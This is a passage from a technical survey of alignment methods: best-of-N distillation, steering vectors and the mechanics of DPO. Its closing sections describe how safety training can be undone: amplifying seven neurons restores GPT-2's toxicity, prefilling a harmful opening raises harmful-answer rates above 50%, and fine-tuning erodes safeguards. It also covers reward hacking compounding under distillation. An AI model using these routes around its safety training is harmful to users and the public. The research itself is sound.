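This is the RLHF objective again, with $\log P_{<}(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that with a small correction to the reward the match is exact. In the three-answer example from the beginning, where the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 is the shared optimum at $\beta = 1/3$ for rewards of −0.36, 0.28 and 0.44. The step from vague to decent is now four times as large as the step from decent to excellent, so best-of-N works harder at avoiding poor answers than at finding the best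 one. Its student is an RLHF model for a different reward. (*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves that, in a simplified model of text, the per-token divergence between best-of-N and the shared optimum shrinks to zero as responses get longer, provided that N grows exponentially with length.)

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained students on the backward objective with PPO. Before training, they estimated $P_{<}$ for each prompt from up to a few hundred base model responses. Increasing N then took no extra compute, because N is only a number in the objective.

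They first tested the method by having GPT-2 write positive movie reviews. Best-of-N had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and the student came closest to it. The student's training method produced half of the points on the trained models' best trade-off curve, whether they measured average reward or win rate. Plain fine-tuning on best-of-N samples gave a poor trade-off.

They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize posts from two Reddit forums about relationships, and a separate, larger reward model scored the summaries. Best-of-100 had the highest average reward and win rate at every temperature, and the student again came closest. The student clearly beat ordinary PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly tied with it at higher ones. In one example, the base model's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, the student's 6.8 and best-of-100's 9.2. The student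 needs only one sample per response instead of 100, but it earns less reward than best-of-100.

Sessa and colleagues trained a small model to imitate best-of-8 sampling when summarizing news articles, using an equal mix of forward and backward KL as the objective. The mix reduced both divergences. It also raised the reward ranking of the model's summaries about as much as backward KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone did.

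### Distilling again and again

A student can become the base model for another round. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 distribution is best-of-4, so M rounds of perfect imitation amount to best-of-$2^M$. Twenty such rounds would match best-of-1,048,576, whose KL divergence from the original model can be up to about 13 nats, even though each round draws only two candidates per prompt.

In Sessa and colleagues' summarization experiments, the reward kept rising over repeated rounds but leveled off when the student imitated best-of-4, 8 or 16 directly. Their full algorithm, J-BOND, compares one student response with two from a slowly updated copy of the student, called the anchor. A response that scores below both anchor responses gets a reward of $-\log 16$, and any other response gets zero. A response of median quality falls below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\log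 2$, the logarithm of its quantile. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND traded off reward against KL better than a standard RL algorithm run at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND for the released Gemma 1.1 models.

Best-of-N sampling from a frozen model can make a response at most N times as likely. Repeatedly distilling the results into the model compounds these increases, much as PPO's steps do, so the total increase can exceed a factor of N.

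The compounding also applies to reward model errors. The overrated response in the earlier example had a base probability of one in a thousand. After ten rounds of perfectly imitating best-of-2, the model would return it 64% of the time. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes their method less prone to reward hacking. That may help when a reward model gives some responses extremely large scores, but it can't help here, because the overrated response also has the highest rank.

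### What carries over to unfamiliar prompts

Amini and colleagues tested the student on posts from other Reddit forums. Neither the student nor best-of-100 did noticeably worse there, so the student kept its advantage over the base model. But the change was mild, since the task and the style of the posts stayed much the same.

Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *Lifted State Policy Optimization*. They generated revisions of a model's answers, used a learned scorer to select the best version, and trained the model to write it directly. On six benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and logic, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 65.9% before training. Plain fine-tuning on selected answers raised this to 70.6%, and the full method, which adds reinforcement learning on the revision steps, reached 71.8%. A two-pass system that revised its answers at test time scored 71.9% but took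 39% longer. The full method also outscored the base model on all five held-out benchmarks. So forward KL can work well, despite Amini and colleagues' poor results with it.

Other students get worse at unfamiliar tasks even when they nearly match their teachers on familiar ones. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned from the larger Qwen3-32B by writing its own responses and matching the teacher's predictions on them. It reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on familiar tasks but fell 3 points below its starting score on unfamiliar ones. The teacher outperformed the original student on most evaluations, so a student that also imitated it on unfamiliar tasks should have improved.

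Longer training can make this worse. *DemoPSD* (2026) tracks a model trained on science questions with SDPO, a method in which the model learns from its own predictions. The model's accuracy on a separate set of graduate-level chemistry questions peaked early at 40.5% and had fallen to 28.6% by the end of training. A modified method that limits how closely the student follows the teacher avoided the decline.

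The choice of training samples also seems to matter more on unfamiliar data. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) compares training search-ranking models on a teacher's fixed outputs with training them on the student's own. Training on the student's own outputs worked better, and the gap widened when the test data came from a different source.

This evidence about distilled decoders is indirect, because none of these three teachers was a reward-guided decoder, and such a decoder might itself fail on the unfamiliar tasks.

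The toy model with two personas predicts a larger gap. A decoder that rewards insecure code leaves the rate of harmful advice at 6%, but a student trained on that decoder's insecure programs could give harmful advice 45% of the time. Both papers on best-of-N distillation appeared before emergent misalignment was discovered. Repeating their method with a reward this narrow would be a useful test, because the student would learn from the outputs of the same decoder it is compared with.

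### What one pass per token can represent

Imitation might also fail because the student cannot represent what the decoder does. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future* that an ordinary language model produces every token with a single pass through the network, however hard that token is to choose. The optimum's next-token probabilities depend on the value function, a sum over all possible continuations, which a single pass may be unable to compute.

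Blondel and colleagues show that the next-token format does not rule this out. They compare *autoregressive* models, which write one token at a time, with *energy-based* models, which give each complete response a score $R$ and a probability proportional to $e^R$. The shared optimum is an energy-based model with $R = \log p + r/\beta$. They prove that, for a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, every energy-based model corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores once $R$ has been divided among the tokens. Each token's score is its own contribution to $R$ plus the value of the resulting text.

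This correspondence assumes that the model can store a separate score for every possible context. Computing those scores directly takes time exponential in the response length. A real network has to estimate them, so Blondel and colleagues also bound the resulting error. For responses of up to $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) \le 2T \max |\text{error in a next-token score}|$$

With 1,000 tokens and no error above 0.001, the divergence is at most 2 nats. By an existing theorem, some transformer can make the error as small as one likes if the width of its internal representations grows with the vocabulary. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network. In tests with tiny vocabularies and short texts, autoregressive and energy-based transformers trained on the same data reached the same minimum loss.

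Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that no autoregressive network of reasonable size can represent certain distributions. They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no fast method can find, even with a polynomial-sized set of precomputed hints for each problem length. A network's weights act as such hints, so the theorem holds however much data and computation went into training.

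Lin and colleagues use logical formulas in their construction. Suppose a prompt contains a formula with 50 true-or-false variables, the base model writes every assignment of values with equal probability, and the reward model strongly penalizes any assignment that makes the formula false. Checking one assignment is easy, but to give the right probability to "true" as the first value, a model has to determine whether any solution begins that way, which in general is as hard as solving the formula. Lin and colleagues prove that compact autoregressive models cannot even approximate all such probabilities to within a constant factor. This is compatible with the result of Blondel and colleagues, because they fix the maximum length and let the network be as large as necessary.

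A frozen model with a reward model has the same difficulty. If only one assignment works, best-of-N needs around $10^{15}$ draws to have a good chance of finding it. However, a decoder can use more computation on a hard prompt than on an easy one, while a student that answers immediately cannot.

Hidden text written before the answer relaxes the limit for some distributions. The forum post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* makes a similar argument from the difficulty of factoring. A program can easily choose two large primes, multiply them, and print the product followed by the primes. A model that writes the product first must then factor it, unless it has already chosen the primes in a hidden scratchpad. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text adds considerable power in general, but in their proof the hidden text comes before the formula as well as the solution, so the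 result doesn't mean that a model can quickly solve a formula someone gives it.

These are worst cases, and much of alignment probably doesn't resemble them. To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to recognize it and begin with "No", without searching through continuations. Proofs and puzzles are more likely to expose the limit. Lin and colleagues also multiplied an autoregressive model's probabilities by the exponential of a learned score for the whole text, which has the same form as the shared optimum. This only slightly improved predictions of held-out text on each of the three datasets they tried.

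### Finding the weights when they exist

Even if suitable weights exist, they may be hard to find. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study models of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x) \, e^{\langle \theta, \phi(x, y) \rangle/\beta}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ holds the adjustable weights. They assume that some $\theta$ gives the shared optimum exactly. The learner doesn't know the true reward and has to pay for each score it requests, as when people rate responses.

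Their first lower bound is another form of the coverage problem and applies to both training and decoding. Any algorithm must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ and the largest factor by which the optimum raises any response's probability.

The second result shows a difference between the two. An algorithm called SpannerSampling does extra computation at inference to choose informative responses. It needs few reward scores, and its running time is polynomial in the coverage factor. Foster and colleagues prove, under a complexity-theoretic assumption, that any method that explores only with models of the form above and outputs one of them needs either many more scores or more than polynomial time.

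The optimum is assumed to be representable, so this limit concerns the search for good weights. It matters most when feedback is scarce. In best-of-N distillation, the reward model already exists and can score as many responses as the developers have the compute to generate, so the theorem is less relevant there.

### Training for a decoder that stays in place

Developers who plan to keep the decoder can train the model to work well with it. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, treat the decoder as a function that turns the model's probabilities into those of the whole system, and train the weights to improve the system's output. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and a checker can pick out a correct answer among N attempts. The system succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. Differentiating its logarithm shows that each fine-tuning update on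 a correct answer should be multiplied by

$$w = \frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}$$

With N = 64, $w$ is about 0.72 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and practically zero for one it solves half the time, so training concentrates on problems where another attempt is still likely to fail.

They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on competition mathematics. Training the model to succeed at least once in 64 attempts raised the share of problems it solved that way from 59.8% to 67.6%. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%, although that drop is not much larger than the standard error. With a majority vote among 16 answers, a version trained for that decoder scored 25.9%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference about as large as the standard error.

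Unlike best-of-N distillation, which prepares a model to work without its decoder, this method makes the model depend on it. Applied to safety, the same formula could leave the model unsafe without the decoder. If a model answers a harmful request safely half the time, best-of-16 with a perfect scorer is safe more than 99.99% of the time. The weight on further safety training would then be about 0.0002, so half of the model's individual responses would remain unsafe. The weights and decoder of such a system therefore have to be judged together.

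### Whether distillation converts one into the other

When distillation succeeds, it converts decoding-time alignment into trained alignment. The student reproduces the decoder's choices on the training prompts, and its behavior on other prompts depends on how the changes to its weights generalize. Because the student no longer uses the reward model, revising that model doesn't change its behavior. Ichihara and colleagues note that best-of-N can use an updated reward model immediately, whereas a trained model needs retraining. A distilled model therefore belongs with RLHF models, even though all its training examples came from a decoder with frozen weights.

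## What each method changes inside the network

Distillation can train a student to give the same responses as its guided decoder on every training prompt. But because the student has new weights and the decoder still uses the old ones, they may differ in their *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Comparing their responses would not reveal this difference.

### What has to change

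Guided decoding that acts only on outputs leaves the base model's activations on any given prefix unchanged. The model's weights are fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations, and the decoder only selects the next token.

Guidance changes which prefixes arise. If the decoder starts a reply with "No" where the base model would usually write "Yes", the activations from then on reflect a refusal in progress. But the base model would have had the same activations if it had sampled "No" without guidance. The preference for "No" is computed in the reward or value model, which has its own activations.

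A trained model can't keep all its activations. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's activations by a matrix, the *unembedding*, to get a logit for each token. If training leaves that matrix alone, new probabilities require new final activations. The formula for the shared optimum $\pi^*$ gives the size of the change. In a model that matches $\pi^*$ exactly, each token's logit moves by

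$$\ell^{\text{trained}}(y_t) - \ell^{\text{base}}(y_t) = \frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

where $V$ is the exact value function and the constant is the same for every candidate token. The trained network therefore has to compute internally how much better one token is than another, while an exact decoder gets this from outside. That remains true when both systems sample perfectly from $\pi^*$, so it is a difference in kind.

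The change that training makes inside the network could still be small. If the base model's activations already separate toxic continuations from harmless ones, training may only have to connect that information to the output. Otherwise, training has to build the distinction.

### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an early model with 24 layers. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses only a network's activations, on about 560,000 online comments that people had labeled toxic or not. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, so the model represented toxicity before any alignment.

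They then looked for the neurons that produce toxic text. Part of each layer, the MLP, computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector entering the MLP and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Neuron $i$ responds when $x$ aligns with its key vector $k_i$, and it then adds a multiple of its value vector $v_i$ to the activations. Among the value vectors closest in direction to the probe, several promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting a scaled copy of just one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

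DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208. Each training pair contrasted an ordinary GPT-2 continuation with a toxic one generated by PPLM, an early guided decoding method that pushes activations toward the attribute a classifier detects.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons activated less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that shifted the activations away from those neurons' keys. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by 10, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it.

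The experiment gives strong evidence that the model's capacity for toxicity survived DPO, but weaker evidence about how DPO worked. Amplifying toxic neurons would probably make the original model more toxic too, so the result shows that those neurons still function but doesn't show that suppressing them accounted for DPO's effect.

### A change across half the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They used *activation patching*, which runs one model with some of its activations replaced by values from another. They ran the original model with the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity set to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have removed most of the toxicity.

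It removed only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different classifier than the earlier study used.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
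| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts in every MLP layer. A neuron's value vector can point toward toxicity or away from it, and its activation can be positive or slightly negative, which gives four groups. DPO tended to lower the activations of neurons that point toward toxicity and raise those of neurons that point away. Patching all the neurons that had shifted in these directions reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

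However, Yang and colleagues selected these groups because they had moved in the helpful direction, while the remaining neurons had moved slightly toward toxicity. The groups also contain more than half of all the MLP neurons, so the result is evidence against a compact mechanism.

The last column shows the results of adjusting activations while the model runs, without DPO or any weight change. The method raises or lowers each activation by 1% in the 55% of neurons in each group whose value vectors align most closely with the probe's direction. Toxicity ended up as low as after DPO, or lower, in all four models. Text quality was slightly worse, with 6% to 11% less overlap with real Wikipedia text than after DPO. For a trait as simple as toxicity, slightly adjusting a frozen network's activations produced most of the effect of training.

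### Between the weights and the output

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts methods of adapting a model by what they modify. Fine-tuning and RLHF modify the weights, prompting modifies the input, and steering modifies the activations. Output-level decoding modifies none of these. Steering vectors are therefore an intermediate case between training and decoding, because they act at inference on frozen weights but change the activations for a given prefix.

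A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts, because later layers combine it with what they already compute. Suppose a neuron that promotes refusals activates only when its input exceeds 1. A dangerous request gives it an input of 0.8 and a harmless one gives it 0.1, so it does not activate on either. A steering vector that adds 0.5 raises the inputs to 1.3 and 0.6, and the neuron now activates only on the dangerous request. A vector that adds 1 makes it activate on both.

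At the last layer there is nothing left to combine the vector with. Apart from a normalization step, adding $s$ to the final activations changes the next-token probabilities to

$$p'(y_t) \propto p(y_t) \, e^{\langle u_{y_t},\, s \rangle}$$

where $u_{y_t}$ is the token's row of the unembedding. This has the same form as guided decoding, except that each token gets the same bonus whatever the prompt says.

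Steering a model with frozen weights can also be equivalent to changing its weights. A vector that a program adds to a layer's output at every token acts as a *bias*, a constant that many networks store among their weights. Developers could write the vector into the model file, and the resulting "trained" model would have exactly the same activations as the "steered" one.

There is some theoretical reason to expect preference training to act like a steering vector. When two candidate tokens follow the same prefix, the logarithm of their odds is linear in the final activations $h$:

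$$\log \frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^-)} = \langle h, \; u_{y^+} - u_{y^-} \rangle$$

The most direct way to favor the preferred token is to move $h$ along the difference between the two rows. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as this kind of steering perturbation. But *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the direction depends on the pair of tokens, so the identity doesn't give one direction for all examples. For whole responses, the identity holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ.

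Whether one vector is enough therefore has to be tested empirically. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the activation differences from individual examples point in more similar directions.

### Fixed vectors in image generators

The most thorough attempt to replace a trained model with fixed vectors is in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), which studies diffusion transformers. These image models turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, the network predicts a *velocity*, the direction in which to change the noisy image. Reinforcement learning had already made the models in the study better at drawing legible text, combining objects correctly or pleasing human judges.

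This method freezes the original generator and adds one vector to the output of each block of layers. The vectors differ between image and text tokens and between early and late steps, but they are the same for all prompts, random seeds and tokens of the same type. For one generator, SD3.5-M, the vectors have 0.29 million parameters in total, compared with 18.8 million in the weight update that reinforcement learning produced.

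To fit the vectors, they generated images with the tuned model and mixed noise back into them. They then adjusted the vectors $s$ until the steered base model predicted the same velocities as the tuned one, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\| \mathbf{v}_{\text{base}+s}(x_t, t, \text{prompt}) - \mathbf{v}_{\text{tuned}}(x_t, t, \text{prompt}) \right\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$. No reward enters the calculation. The table shows what percentage of the tuned model's gain in reward each kind of vector recovered on test prompts.

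| Generator | Reward | Average activation change | Fitted vectors | Vectors trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0 | 90.8 | 103.6 |
| SD3.5-M | Human preference, no KL penalty | 70.8 | 95.2 | – |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5 | 94.4 | 104.6 |
| SD3.5-M | Correct composition | 12.2 | 95.9 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7 | 90.0 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, second scorer | 79.0 | 96.3 | – |

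The fitted vectors recovered at least 90% of the gain in all six models. They also reproduced a side effect of reinforcement learning for human preference, which had cut the variety among images generated from the same prompt to 51.7% of its original level. The vectors cut it to 52.2%.

These results show only that fixed vectors can imitate an already tuned model. The tuned model determined which way to push, much as the small chat model does in proxy-tuning. So Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly on the reward, starting from zero and keeping the generator frozen. For both rewards they tried, training the vectors raised the reward slightly more than training the weights did. Human raters had no significant preference between the two sets of images.

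Since the vectors contain nothing about the prompt, the frozen generator has to supply everything specific to it, such as the letters on a sign. The vectors partly change how strongly each region of the image attends to the prompt. Suppose an image token gives a share $m$ of its attention to the text, and steering shifts the attention keys of all the text tokens by the same vector $\delta$. The new share $m'$ satisfies

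$$\frac{m'}{1 - m'} = \frac{m}{1 - m} \, e^{q \cdot \delta / \sqrt{d}}$$

where $q$ is the image token's query and $d$ is its dimension. If the exponent is 1, a share of 0.20 rises to 0.40. For an image token whose query is perpendicular to $\delta$, the share doesn't change. (In the real network this holds only approximately, because normalization makes the shift differ between tokens.)

An intervention suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same route. Meral and colleagues ran the steered model but gave its image tokens the text information from the unsteered model. This preserved only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the gain in human preference. In the models with tuned weights, the same intervention preserved 26.4% and 24.5%, respectively.

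Fixed vectors worked less well when fine-tuning had taught a generator something new. For six fictional people who were not in the base model's training data, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness from fine-tuning, and a weight update with the same number of parameters did better. After reinforcement learning, a weight update of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors.

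### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) proved in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. They consider a simplified layer that outputs $x + W F(x)$, its input plus a weighted set of features. Fine-tuning $W$ can change the features' weights but not the $x$ term. Their form of steering applies a linear map to the sum, so it changes both terms together.

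Suppose every quantity is a single number, with $W = 1$ and $F(x)$ equal to $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The output then has a slope of 2 for positive $x$ and 1 for negative $x$. Fine-tuning $W$ can change only the first slope, for example to 3. Steering can only scale both slopes by the same factor, for example to 4 and 2. A fixed vector shifts the output up or down without changing either slope.

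The theorem holds $F$ fixed and covers a single layer. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change $F$, and other layers in a deep network may make up for what one layer can't do, so the result doesn't show how much two complete systems must differ. In practice, input-dependent steering after each block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. Training weights and steering together surpassed training either one alone by up to 3.8%.

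Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out when a constant can stand in for a weight change. Let $\lambda$ scale the change from none ($\lambda = 0$) to all of it ($\lambda = 1$). The activations for prompt $x$ are then

$$h(x, \lambda) = h(x, 0) + \lambda\, d(x) + \text{error}$$

where $d(x)$ is the direction in which the activations start to move. The error grows with $\lambda^2$ and with how sharply the path curves. A second error arises because a constant vector has to replace $d(x)$, which varies from prompt to prompt, with its average. The substitution is therefore most accurate for small weight changes that push every prompt in about the same direction.

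These bounds concern how well a vector reproduces activations, which the image results show is different from how well it reproduces outputs. For legible text, adding the tuned model's average activation change recovered only 21.5% of the gain. The part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to that average kept 96% of their gain. So the fitted vectors produced nearly the same reward while changing activations in a way that barely resembled the tuned model's average change.

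### The same experiment in language models

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent experiment on text in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They added one trainable vector after every layer of a frozen language model and trained the vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table compares the accuracy (%) of the resulting models with that of models whose weights they trained in full on the same reward.

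| Model | GSM8K: base | Full training | Vectors only | MATH: base | Full training | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gain from full training. Some of that gain probably comes from formatting. Only answers inside a specified box count as correct, which may be why two of the base models score close to zero. A fixed vector could supply a constant push toward the right format.

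Results were mixed on the dataset not used for training. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vectors scored higher on MATH than full training did for three of the four models. After training on MATH, they scored lower on GSM8K for three of the four.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the same group (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time to see how it worked. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of that improvement. A guided decoder could also make "To" more likely, without changing any activations.

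Vectors at earlier layers often reached similar or better accuracy in a different way. The vector added after the second-to-last layer worked mainly through the final layer's MLP and promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution". When the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer. By the final layer, the effects of vectors from all earlier layers resembled one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.75) but had little in common with the effect of the last-layer vector (about 0.21), so the same reward had produced at least two mechanisms in the same frozen network.

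Vectors that make models refuse requests also seem to leave much of the network's routing unchanged. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families, so the vectors mostly changed the information attention passed along rather than which tokens it came from.

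In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models to reason at length. They gave each frozen base model between 5 and 15 steering vectors, each for one kind of step, such as checking a result. Wherever the base model and the trained model would write different tokens, a classifier used the trained model's activations to choose which vector to add. The steered base models recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gain from imitating another model's written reasoning, although both kinds of trained model had similar test scores.

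They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation installs new ones. The 76% figure carries the same caveat as the fitted image vectors, because the classifier uses the trained model throughout. The source of the training text may also explain part of the contrast. The imitating models learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning may include steps that their base models rarely take. A model trained on its own guided outputs learns only from text that its base model can already write, so it may look more like a model trained with reinforcement learning.

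### Redirected machinery or different computation

The experiments on fixed vectors suggest that training mostly redirects what the base model can already do. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found support for this in models that had gone through full alignment, including fine-tuning on demonstrations. They located factual knowledge by swapping activations between true and false statements and noting where the swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its aligned version correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was also nearly the same in both models.

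Other parts had changed. Activations from the base model still worked when Du and colleagues inserted them into the aligned model, but the aligned model's activations often failed in the base model. This suggests that alignment had added new representations of facts. The direction associated with refusal differed between the models. The aligned model's direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect on the aligned model.

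Different computations can also earn equal reward. Sinii and colleagues showed this within one network by training vectors at different layers, and Venhoff and colleagues' study of two kinds of reasoning model suggests it also happens across training methods. The two skull-drawing networks illustrated the same possibility.

These two readings are compatible, and both are probably partly right. Vectors trained directly on a reward show that the reward doesn't require new computation that depends on the input. Ordinary training may still add such computation, because it can change every weight and so can reach a different solution. In one image generator, steering and reinforcement learning share a route through attention. This is the best evidence that the two methods sometimes do the same thing, but it covers only two rewards.

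In terms of the value function, redirection should be enough when the base model already represents what the reward depends on. Toxicity clearly meets this condition, and refusal and legible text appear to. An unfamiliar face does not, and fixed vectors did worse in that case. Many human preferences, such as for well-argued long answers, might or might not meet it.

A change that amounts to a constant shift is also risky because it acts on every prompt, including those the reward never covered. For example, Cao and colleagues' steering vectors spread misbehavior from coding to other subjects.

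The language-model experiments that trained vectors directly on a reward used mathematics tasks. To extend them to alignment, researchers could train vectors and full weights on the same preference reward model with the same $\beta$, stop when the average reward and KL divergence matched, and add a best-of-N decoder for comparison. If the steered and fully trained models behaved alike on unfamiliar prompts while the decoder behaved differently, the likely cause would be that both kinds of training change activations, whether or not the change is stored in the weights. If the steered model behaved more like the decoder, the fully trained model would more likely differ because of the extra freedom of training every weight.

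## Which is harder to remove

Alignment training mostly seems to redirect abilities the base model already has. DPO, for example, did not remove GPT-2's capacity to produce toxic text. Unaligned behavior may therefore still be recoverable after training, as it is when a decoder steers a frozen model. How much work recovery takes depends on what a person can access.

### Three levels of access

Users of a hosted service send prompts, and the provider runs the model. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the provider trains and runs a modified copy. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or retrain the model themselves.

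| Access | Guided decoding | Trained alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Users can't switch it off | Users can't change it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Provider can keep it running on the modified model | Customers' examples can erode it |
| Released weights | Absent unless the new operator adds it | Present until the new operator trains it away |

A safeguard can survive unusual prompts, further training or a change of operator, but surviving one is little evidence that it will survive the others. Alignment imposed at decoding may handle unusual prompts very well and still disappear when somebody else runs the model, because the weights file doesn't contain it. Trained alignment comes with the file, but a new operator can train the model further, which may remove it.

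*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between two kinds of defenses against harmful fine-tuning. Some constrain the fine-tuning itself or repair the model afterwards, so they need a provider in control. Only defenses that developers build in before release can protect open weights.

### A safeguard in the first few tokens

Even users who can only send text to a model can sometimes get around its training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced several such weaknesses to safety training mainly affecting the first few tokens of a response.

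Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from another model. They fed these answers token by token to a base model and its safety-trained version, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

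The opening has so much influence because a base model already knows how refusals go. When the researchers made the Llama base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore achieve a lot by making such openings more likely. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \; \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

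where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Shrinking the first factor is enough to make the whole product small, even if the second stays as it was in the base model.

The weakness shows when something other than the model determines how the response begins. With the first tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the safety-trained models' harmful rates rose from near zero to over 50%. (At least one commercial service let users write the start of a response in 2024.)

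The shared optimum $\pi^*$ would not necessarily fail in this way. Suppose the base model returns to a refusal 1% of the time after a harmful opening, and the reward model scores such a recovery 5 points above a fully harmful answer. At $\beta = 1$, an exact decoder would recover about 60% of the time, because it computes the value of each continuation from the text so far, regardless of who wrote the opening.

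RLHF only weakly rewards a model for learning this recovery. The divergence of a trained model from $\pi^*$ is a sum over partial responses, each weighted by how often the model itself produces it. If the model writes a harmful opening once in a million responses, an error of 5 nats after that opening adds only 0.000005 nats to the total. A model could match $\pi^*$ almost perfectly by this measure and still fail whenever a user supplies the opening. An exact match would remove the problem, but no realistic test on the model's own responses could distinguish an exact match from one this close.

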